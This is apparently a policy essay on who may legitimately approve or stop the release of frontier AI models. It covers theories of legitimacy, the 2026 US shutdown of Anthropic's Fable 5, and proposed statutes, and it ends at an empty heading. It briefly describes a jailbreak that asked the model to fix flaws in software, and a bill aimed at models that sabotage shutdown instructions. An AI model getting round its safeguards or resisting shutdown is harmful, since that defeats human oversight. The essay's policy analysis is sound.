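*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Gilad Abiri, 2026) draws on Beetham but stays closer to Weber. Abiri mainly argues that an institution's good performance does not make people believe its power is rightful. Social media companies gave billions of people an easy way to publish, and many of them still came to ask why a handful of firms should make the rules for public speech. Abiri expects AI companies to face the same reaction and proposes three principles for avoiding it.

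The first is integration, which means important rules for AI should come from institutions that people already regard as entitled to make them, such as legislatures and public agencies. Companies could also write codes under a regulator's supervision. The hospital-saving company fails this requirement because it wrote its own rule.

Familiarity, the second principle, means that people can find the rules, understand what an AI system is doing in their lives, and predict outcomes well enough to act. Abiri recommends plain-language rulebooks, stable categories, and notice before major changes. Anthropic publishes its scaling policy, but the policy went through five versions between February and July 2026. A hospital manager could easily find the current version and still have little idea what the company would do with its next model.

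The third principle, contestation, means that people should be able to challenge a decision, have somebody impartial reconsider it promptly, and get an explanation and a remedy. The company must not choose which cases the reviewers hear or what evidence they see. Abiri mostly has in mind decisions about individuals, such as a rejected application, which a reviewer can correct afterwards. For open weights, however, the review would have to come before the release.

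Abiri warns that companies may win trust with ceremonies that change nothing, such as consultations that don't affect decisions. Research Abiri cites makes this a serious worry. Fu, Xu and Zhang found that in China, orderly legal procedure alone made people regard policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate. A chance to be heard, neutrality and respectful treatment had a larger effect. A government or company can therefore be accepted without having a right to rule, so public acceptance of a release would be weak evidence that whoever approved it was entitled to.

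Acceptance still has practical value. Landemore and Tasioulas argue in *We need to democratize AI* that OpenAI's board had to reverse its 2023 firing of Sam Altman partly because it lacked legitimacy. The directors gave only a vague explanation and seemed accountable to nobody. Even with a better explanation, the board might have given in to pressure from employees and investors. But directors are easier to push aside when they cannot show why anyone should obey them, which should worry people who rely on a company's board to stop a dangerous release.

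### One decision under different theories

The table applies these theories to the company that wisely withholds its model, to the same company if it had wrongly released the model, and to a regulator that withholds the same model. The regulator is a public agency that an elected legislature set up by law.

| Source of legitimacy | The company wisely withholds | The company wrongly releases | The regulator withholds |
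|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Legitimate, because it imposes nothing on anyone | Illegitimate, because patients never accepted the risk | Doubtful, because the company never agreed to obey |
| Better judgement (Raz) | Legitimate if the company is reliably the best judge | Possibly legitimate, if such mistakes are rare | Legitimate if it judges better or needs to coordinate developers |
| An equal say (Christiano, Kolodny) | Illegitimate | Illegitimate | Legitimate if it answers to people with equal votes |
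| Non-domination (Pettit) | Illegitimate, because the company could change its mind | Illegitimate, and criminals gain power as well | Legitimate if citizens can check the regulator |
| Input (Scharpf) | Fails | Fails | Passes, through the legislature |
| Output (Scharpf) | Good result, but no assurance of another | Fails | Passes if it is set up to keep serving the public |
| Throughput (Schmidt) | Depends on how openly it decided | Depends on how openly it decided | Depends on how openly it decided |
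| Public acceptance (Beetham, Abiri) | Doubtful, because people may like the decision but not the company's right to make it | Unlikely | Likely, if people know the regulator and can challenge it |

The second column has the same decision-maker as the first but a worse result. Christiano's and Pettit's verdicts stay the same, because they care about how the company stands in relation to everyone else, and a lucky or skilful choice doesn't change that. The last column has the same result as the first but a different decision-maker, and this reverses both verdicts. Raz would mainly ask whether the new decision-maker has better judgement. The three theorists disagree about how much a good outcome matters because they disagree about whether authority is valuable for its results or for the way it lets people live together as equals.

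### Does the public know enough to decide?

Defenders of private control can reply to Christiano and Pettit that voters should not decide on releases because most of them lack the expertise. Most voters could not explain how a frontier model works, let alone read a cyber evaluation. Plato made a similar argument against democracy, which he compared to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them can navigate.

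The philosopher Jason Brennan gives this worry a moral basis. He argues that a defendant has a right not to go to prison on the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence, and that citizens similarly have a right not to live under decisions made by incompetent voters. If he is right, a public vote on a model could wrong the patients it was meant to include. This is a better argument than an appeal to efficiency because it rests on the patients' own rights.

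Knowing more than other people does not by itself give someone the right to decide for them. David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". Hershovitz adds that experts are harder to identify in morality and politics than in medicine. A patient can often tell whether a treatment worked, but nobody has a comparable way to check who is best at deciding how much danger strangers should bear.

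That decision is only partly technical. Suppose all the experts agree that releasing a model would save 100 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but would also create a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people. On average, the attacks would kill 50 people a year, half as many as the release would save. Someone could accept every figure and still oppose the release, and more testing of the model would not show that she was wrong. She might think it worse to help cause a death than to fail to prevent one, or she might live in a country that would suffer the attack but could not afford the medicines.

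The line between facts and values is not always this clear. A voter who opposes the release because he thinks the chance of an attack is 90% has made a factual mistake, and experts should correct it. But experts also rely on values when they decide when they have enough evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that a scientist should want stronger evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse. METR's dispute with Anthropic over misalignment was partly about how much confidence the evidence justified. How confident a company should be before it sells a model depends partly on how bad a mistake would be for other people.

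Other dangerous industries have separated the decision about how much risk is acceptable from the technical work of measuring it. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living nearby already face. Engineers calculate whether a plant meets the goal, but commissioners chosen by an elected president and Senate set it, so the public did not have to understand reactor physics to have a say.

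The competence objection is therefore a good reason not to hold a referendum on each model and to give experts a large part in any decision. It does not show that those experts should work for the company that profits from the release, or that they should choose how much risk is acceptable. It also counts against any public body that lacks the staff or access to judge a model properly, even if that body has the right to decide.

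### Five tests for real arrangements

None of these theories is generally accepted, so the most practical way to judge a real arrangement is to check it against conditions that several of them support. The first four conditions concern the right to decide, and outside emergencies the fifth cannot replace them, however fully it is met.

1. Authorisation. The people exposed to the decision, or representatives they chose, should have given the decision-maker this particular power. A law that merely leaves companies alone does not do this.
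2. Public reasons. The decision-maker should explain the choice well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether it stayed within its powers. It can keep the details of a software flaw secret and still explain why it accepted the remaining risk.
3. Contestation. People outside the organisation should be able to challenge the decision before someone impartial, who can see the evidence and order a remedy.
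4. Power to reverse. Someone who answers to the public should be able to stop or undo the release, and to replace decision-makers who do badly. For open weights, the power to stop a release has to work before publication.
5. Competence. Whoever decides should have the skill, information and time to understand the model, and no financial stake that could distort their judgement.

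## Is control by an elected government enough?

Under several theories of legitimacy, an agency that answers to an elected legislature has a better claim than a company to decide whether a dangerous model is released. In 2026 the US government began to take part in such decisions, but Congress had passed no law setting out how it should do so. President Trump's officials relied instead on an executive order, export controls, private requests and a signed pledge.

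### An order that disclaimed licensing

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, to assess models' hacking skills through a classified process and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose with officials. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

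Some press reports described a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days cover only the period before the trusted partners get access, and that the order sets no date for public release. A developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. The essay suggests that this would suit the largest developers, who would help design the scheme and could use it to keep smaller rivals out. It also argues that the disclaimer conceded little, because the president could not lawfully have created a licence requirement without a statute.

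*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, raises a different worry, that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers refuse to join. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his officials gave developers a strong reason to join.

### Ninety minutes to withdraw a model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection.

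Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

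On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at Anthropic, they called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

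The two sides disagree about why this happened. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if, instead of dismissing the problem, Anthropic had fixed it or paused access.

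Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over Mythos Preview. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

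Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said the letter named no specific danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases.

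Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed such a power in his June essay, where he also asked for protection against political favouritism.

Later evidence supports Anthropic on the technical point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit from Amazon's research. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's research, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion. Still, Anthropic had spent two months warning that models of this class were too dangerous for general sale, so officials who heard about a hole in the safeguards two days after launch had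 some reason to fear worse ones.

### Back on private terms

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets his department impose a licence requirement on a company's export with immediate effect. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But people who use a hosted model never receive its weights, and export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to such use.

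Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a further problem with the letter, which cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain what military use the models had. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

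It did so in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available to everyone again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

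Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but rejects more harmless coding requests. Customers got back a slightly different product because of negotiations they could not follow. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, complains that the private deal gives the next company no guidance. Anthropic could hardly hold out for better terms. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown would have hung over the sale.

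### Permission that officially did not exist

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it was complying because this looked like the quickest route to a wide release, and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

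After further tests by a Commerce Department centre, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in early July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. In an interview that day, relayed by Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent over the preceding weeks.

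The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have launched without asking anyone. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic refuse a request and lose its two best models the same day. Under de facto licensing, companies need permission in practice although no law requires it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together created such a system, though no single step did. The libertarian Cato Institute shares much of this left-leaning group's concern. Cato reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

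It is harder to tell whether the administration was singling Anthropic out. On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still largely offline, OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos and met far less resistance (Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026)). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the controls on Anthropic. But the government restrained OpenAI within days, which suggests that it was not acting only on a grudge against Anthropic. Published criteria would have made it much easier to check whether officials treated similar models alike.

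### A secret framework and a public pledge

The June order gave officials until August to write the voluntary framework. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that they met the deadline but did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unpublished, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

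Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, whose release nobody can undo. Officials may have left them out because they trail the frontier by some months, but models that were at the frontier in June would still be dangerous in December.

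On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two-page text describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

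The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The Cato Institute objects that nobody knows which agency will judge whether companies keep such commitments, or what would count as breaking them. In under four months, the administration went from forcing a model off the market to letting firms and the auditors they hire check compliance.

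### A company that refused the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had begun earlier in the year over how the military could use its models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan report that no US business had received this label before.

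Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling was still in force in mid-November, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

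Elected politicians decide what the armed forces may do, within the law, and voters can remove them. The government therefore has a serious argument that if a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, its unelected executives are making defence policy. A company that hosts a model might also be able to alter it or switch it off during an operation, which a rifle maker can't do.

On the other side, declining to help someone is different from ruling over them. Where executions are legal, a doctor may still refuse to carry one out, and the state can find someone else. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using AI. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

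How far a company may refuse to supply the government depends partly on whether the government has other suppliers. If only one firm could provide something the country needed to repel an invasion, its refusal would amount to a veto over national defence. But the government could ask Congress for a law compelling supply, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets presidents order firms to put some defence contracts first. A government that dislikes a supplier's conditions may also buy elsewhere, but punishing the supplier for insisting on them is much harder to defend.

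A person can consistently think that the government should be able to stop Anthropic from releasing a model but not force the company to help with surveillance. A dangerous release exposes strangers to a risk, whereas turning down a contract usually doesn't change their situation.

### What an election authorises

Voters elected Trump, not Amodei, so the president's officials have a much better claim to make decisions about public safety. But a US president's powers come from the Constitution and laws that Congress passes. Winning an election does not add to them, and no law had given anyone the specific task of licensing AI models.

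Voters also had little chance to approve such a power. Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's AI order on the grounds that it held back innovation, and his own order disclaimed licensing ten days before the controls on Anthropic. Officials therefore cannot rely on the election alone to justify the June controls, though this does not by itself make the controls illegitimate, since politicians often have to deal with problems that nobody raised in the campaign.

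An American election also cannot authorise anything on behalf of people abroad. Nolan quotes a British member of parliament, Al Carns, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

### Secret criteria and weak review

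The government's actions differed in their legal force and in how much officials published.

| Action | Force on developers | What officials published |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Voluntary | The full text |
| Export controls, 12 June | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties | Not the letter, which Bloomberg published four days later |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6, June | No legal force | No criteria for approving customers |
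| Lifting of controls, 30 June | Conditional, with a threat to reimpose them | A post by Lutnick, but not the full terms |
| Framework, August | Voluntary | Nothing of its contents |
| Accord, 29 September | "Morally binding" | The full text |

Officials published the full text of two documents, neither of which binds a developer. They kept secret the one order that did.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detailed tests of hacking skill could help hackers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may want to review frontier models before release. But she points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Developers could tell whether a rule applied to them without learning how officials tested their products.

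Without public criteria, officials can favour whom they like. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refusing its Democratic counterpart. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the published order would prevent it. Companies that do not know the rules also have a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the officials who apply them. The Cato Institute fears that a president could use the same power against a chatbot whose answers he considered "too woke".

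A statute would help because legislators would have to argue in public about who decides and on what grounds. It would also give judges a standard for reviewing decisions. They have little to go on now, and the 2018 export-control law exempts decisions made under it from the main statute that people use to challenge federal agencies in court. In the Pentagon dispute, where review was stronger, judges examined the government's case and rejected one of its two designations. By contrast, Anthropic got Fable 5 back online by negotiating, without a court first deciding whether the government had the right to take it offline.

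Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes a similar distinction. It argues that private companies should not decide what risks society bears and that licensing may be necessary, but calls this version arbitrary because officials acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds. By this standard, the government improved on private control in one way, because someone outside the company could stop a release. But it gave the public little explanation and gave people who disagreed little chance to challenge the decision before someone impartial.

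### Emergencies and secrets

Defenders of the administration can reply that officials may have to act on a danger before legislation can pass. John Locke argued that rulers need some power to act for the public good without the law's permission, because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything. If criminals are already using a flaw, officials may have hours to respond, and a public explanation could teach other criminals how to exploit it. In June, officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the Fable 5 jailbreak. Nolan notes that their evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

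This is a good defence of acting quickly on incomplete evidence. Even the Center for American Progress allows that the June controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But an emergency does not justify the secrecy that followed. By 1 July Anthropic had publicly described the flaw and blocked it, so officials could have explained their decision without helping attackers. They also had two months to write the August framework, and chose to keep it secret. The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence, which would let them act quickly without keeping the power indefinitely.

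The strongest recent case for secrecy comes from the discovery of cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. They told the US government first, and their announcement did not reveal their methods or name the algorithms. They did say that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch to those standards faster. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

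Publishing the methods immediately could have exposed anyone who relied on those algorithms, so the companies were right to hold them back. But two companies and the US government then controlled who learned enough to prepare. A bank in a country that nobody had briefed knew something was wrong but could not tell which systems to replace first.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

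The voluntary 30-day review might not have caught the problem, because it is timed to a planned release. The companies were still testing these models when the models found the weaknesses, and had to decide for themselves whom to tell.

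## Could a law let public bodies approve or stop a release?

In June 2026 US officials took a model off the market under an export-control law that Congress had not written for that purpose. Congress could instead pass a statute that sets out who may stop a model, on what grounds and for how long. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed four main designs, which differ most in when officials may act and in what happens if they do nothing.

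An imaginary case helps to compare them. A large US developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to put it on general sale on 1 April. The model can break into hospital computer systems, but the developer has added filters that it believes will keep criminals from using this ability. On 10 April outside researchers find a way round the filters. On 20 April a gang uses the same method to shut down several hospitals.

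### Four designs, one model

Under approval regulation, a company must show that its product is acceptable before selling it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) take three US regulators as models. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through several stages of development. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. An AI regulator could likewise require separate approvals for training a model, selling access to it and publishing its weights.

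In the imaginary case, the developer hands over its evidence on 1 March and waits. If the agency's testers find the trick, the gang never gets to use it. But they might miss it, as the developer did, and the model would then go on sale with the government's approval. The design's main advantage is that the developer, which holds most of the evidence, has to prove its case. Its main drawback is that it delays harmless models too.

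A Just Security essay proposes a power to pause a release when a model crosses a threshold fixed in advance. Regulators would not oversee training and would test a model only when its developer wanted to make it broadly available, much as they run stress tests on banks. The essay considers California's definition of a catastrophe, based on 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a reasonable threshold. Under a power to pause, a release would presumably go ahead unless officials objected, so fewer good models would be held up than if each needed approval. But officials would have to predict the damage. A cyberattack that shut down several hospitals might kill five people or 200, and a test of a model's hacking skill cannot show which. A company could also avoid the test by giving a model only to chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

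The Atlantic Council proposes letting officials suspend a model already on sale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, would first have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. The department's export-control bureau could then order the suspension. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Requiring such a finding would have prevented the June order against Anthropic, since nobody had shown that Fable 5 was doing broad harm. But in the imaginary case, it would also prevent officials from acting on 10 April, because the hospitals are still running.

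The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the risk has not yet caused harm. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the flaw. The developer could request a hearing within ten days. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence. A final order would require written findings and lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

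The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, but for a different danger. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could intervene if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Before shutting down the whole system, they could order a company to limit access or disable one capability. The attack on the hospitals might not qualify, because the model did what the gang asked.

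The last design, Ball's voluntary scheme, relies on private inspectors. Developers who join would accept oversight in return for protection from lawsuits over misuse. The government would authorise several competing private bodies to check that members meet a heightened standard of care. The scheme changes nothing unless the imaginary developer has joined. In that case an inspector may notice the weak filters in March, but if the inspector misses them, the hospitals may be unable to sue the developer.

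*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes making such oversight compulsory. The government would decide what results it wants, and companies would have to buy oversight from a government-licensed private regulator. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" with access to their unredacted records. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. If it reached that conclusion on 10 April, the Secretary would know a week before the attack, but the verifier could not stop the sale itself.

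| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Speed | Developer's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A developer wants to release a model | A public agency | The developer must show that the model is acceptable | Weeks or months, before the public faces any risk | To a court, against a refusal |
| Pause at a harm threshold | A model crosses a line set in advance | A public agency | Officials' own tests | Before release, if the tests finish in time | Just Security does not specify one |
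| Emergency suspension, Atlantic Council version | Broad, ongoing harm | CAISI makes the finding and the export bureau gives the order | A written finding | After harm begins | Through a process published in advance |
| Emergency suspension, FRONTIER Act version | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination, then written findings | As soon as the developer receives the order | A hearing, then a federal court |
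| Licensed private verifiers | Regular checks on the company | A private body that answers to a public licensor | The company's internal records | Continuous, but a verifier may only be able to report | Depends on the scheme |

The last column covers only developers, because the proposals say little about appeals by anyone else. A hospital that thought officials had been too lenient would have the best chance of challenging them under the first design, because an approval is a formal decision, which people can challenge in court if they can show that it harms them. Under the other designs, officials might let a release go ahead by doing nothing, and since 1985 the US Supreme Court has presumed that judges cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce the law.

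A law could combine these designs. For example, it could require approval for models with dangerous capabilities and also let a public body suspend a model in an emergency if testers missed a flaw. The approval requirement would have to cover open-weight models, because a suspension cannot recall weights that have already been released.

### How voters' authority reaches a technical decision

Voters cannot judge a cyber evaluation, but a statute can make the official who does accountable to them. Voters elect legislators, who decide how much risk is acceptable. An agency measures whether a particular model exceeds that limit, and judges check that the agency has followed the law. If voters dislike the results, they can elect legislators who will change the limit. Because an agency engineer applies a limit that elected legislators set, she has a right to block a model, which an equally skilled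 engineer at the company lacks.

That holds only if legislators have really set one. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. It does not specify whose benefits count, or whether faster medical research can make up for deaths in a cyberattack. In practice, Congress would leave much of the value judgement to private verifiers. Congress could instead ask the agency to propose a numerical limit and then vote on it.

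Industry can also gain too much influence over the people who check it. Under the bill, each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier. Similarly, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence and disclose their funding. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach and where Ball has been a fellow, argues that competing verifiers accountable for real-world results can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. But the bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they commit wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk little more than its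 licence.

Companies can also influence a law before it passes. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) relays a journalist's account of how Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. A federal law based on those would meet less resistance from the industry and so be easier to pass, but that wouldn't show it was strict enough.

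Political pressure is harder to keep out of the decision. The FRONTIER Act gives the final say to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. The Secretary appoints a new Under Secretary for AI Security and must consult them, but does not need their agreement. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing the release of one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Moving the power to an independent agency might not help much, because the Supreme Court has in recent years widened presidents' power to dismiss agency leaders.

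The bill relies instead on procedure. The Secretary would have to publish his final orders, though he could redact them, and a federal court could overturn arbitrary ones. The bill would also forbid any other federal action, including by the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another order like the one in June, unless officials could persuade a judge they had acted for a different reason.

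Even honest officials need the skill to judge a model. According to the Atlantic Council, CAISI lacks money and a confirmed director. A House draft from June, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, would authorise $100 million a year for the centre. Anthropic promised its Glasswing partners the same amount in usage credits for a single model. The Atlantic Council adds that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a suspension, so the Council opposes a review threshold that depends on what companies volunteer.

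People abroad have no vote in this chain. A statute could at least require officials to count harm to them, but the FRONTIER Act does not specify whether deaths abroad matter as much as deaths at home.

### What the US Constitution allows

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run an approval system for AI. This fits the democratic argument for a statute, because officials could not claim such a power from an old law written for another purpose.

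According to the same paper, slow procedure is the largest obstacle to approval regulation. Agencies normally have to propose a rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule takes effect. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its first rules, almost three times as long as Anthropic took between announcing Mythos Preview and putting a similar model on general sale. Congress could shorten the delay by writing the main thresholds into the statute, but the thresholds would then become outdated sooner.

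Whether such a law would violate free speech is less settled. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that his code was speech. As Mark and Scher recount, an appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version that instructs a machine and people do not normally read. The case never reached the Supreme Court.

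Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if judges decided that weights were protected too, they expect an approval system to survive if it gave developers enough procedural protection. They are less confident that courts would uphold a law making AI research secret, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

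Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and the film-maker must get a prompt decision from a judge. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, but a developer might have to wait up to 45 days before asking a court to review an order, unless it challenged the constitutionality of the law. If weights are speech, that delay could be a serious weakness in the Act when an order forbids a company to publish them.

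The Constitution also forbids the government to take someone's property without due process. Mark and Scher see little danger here if the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and from when. A company with a model already on sale would probably have a stronger claim to a hearing than one still waiting for approval, because it has customers and contracts to lose. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize and destroy food they judged rotten without first hearing from the owner, because the owner could sue them later if they were wrong. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders follow the same pattern.

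### Would a law do more harm than good?

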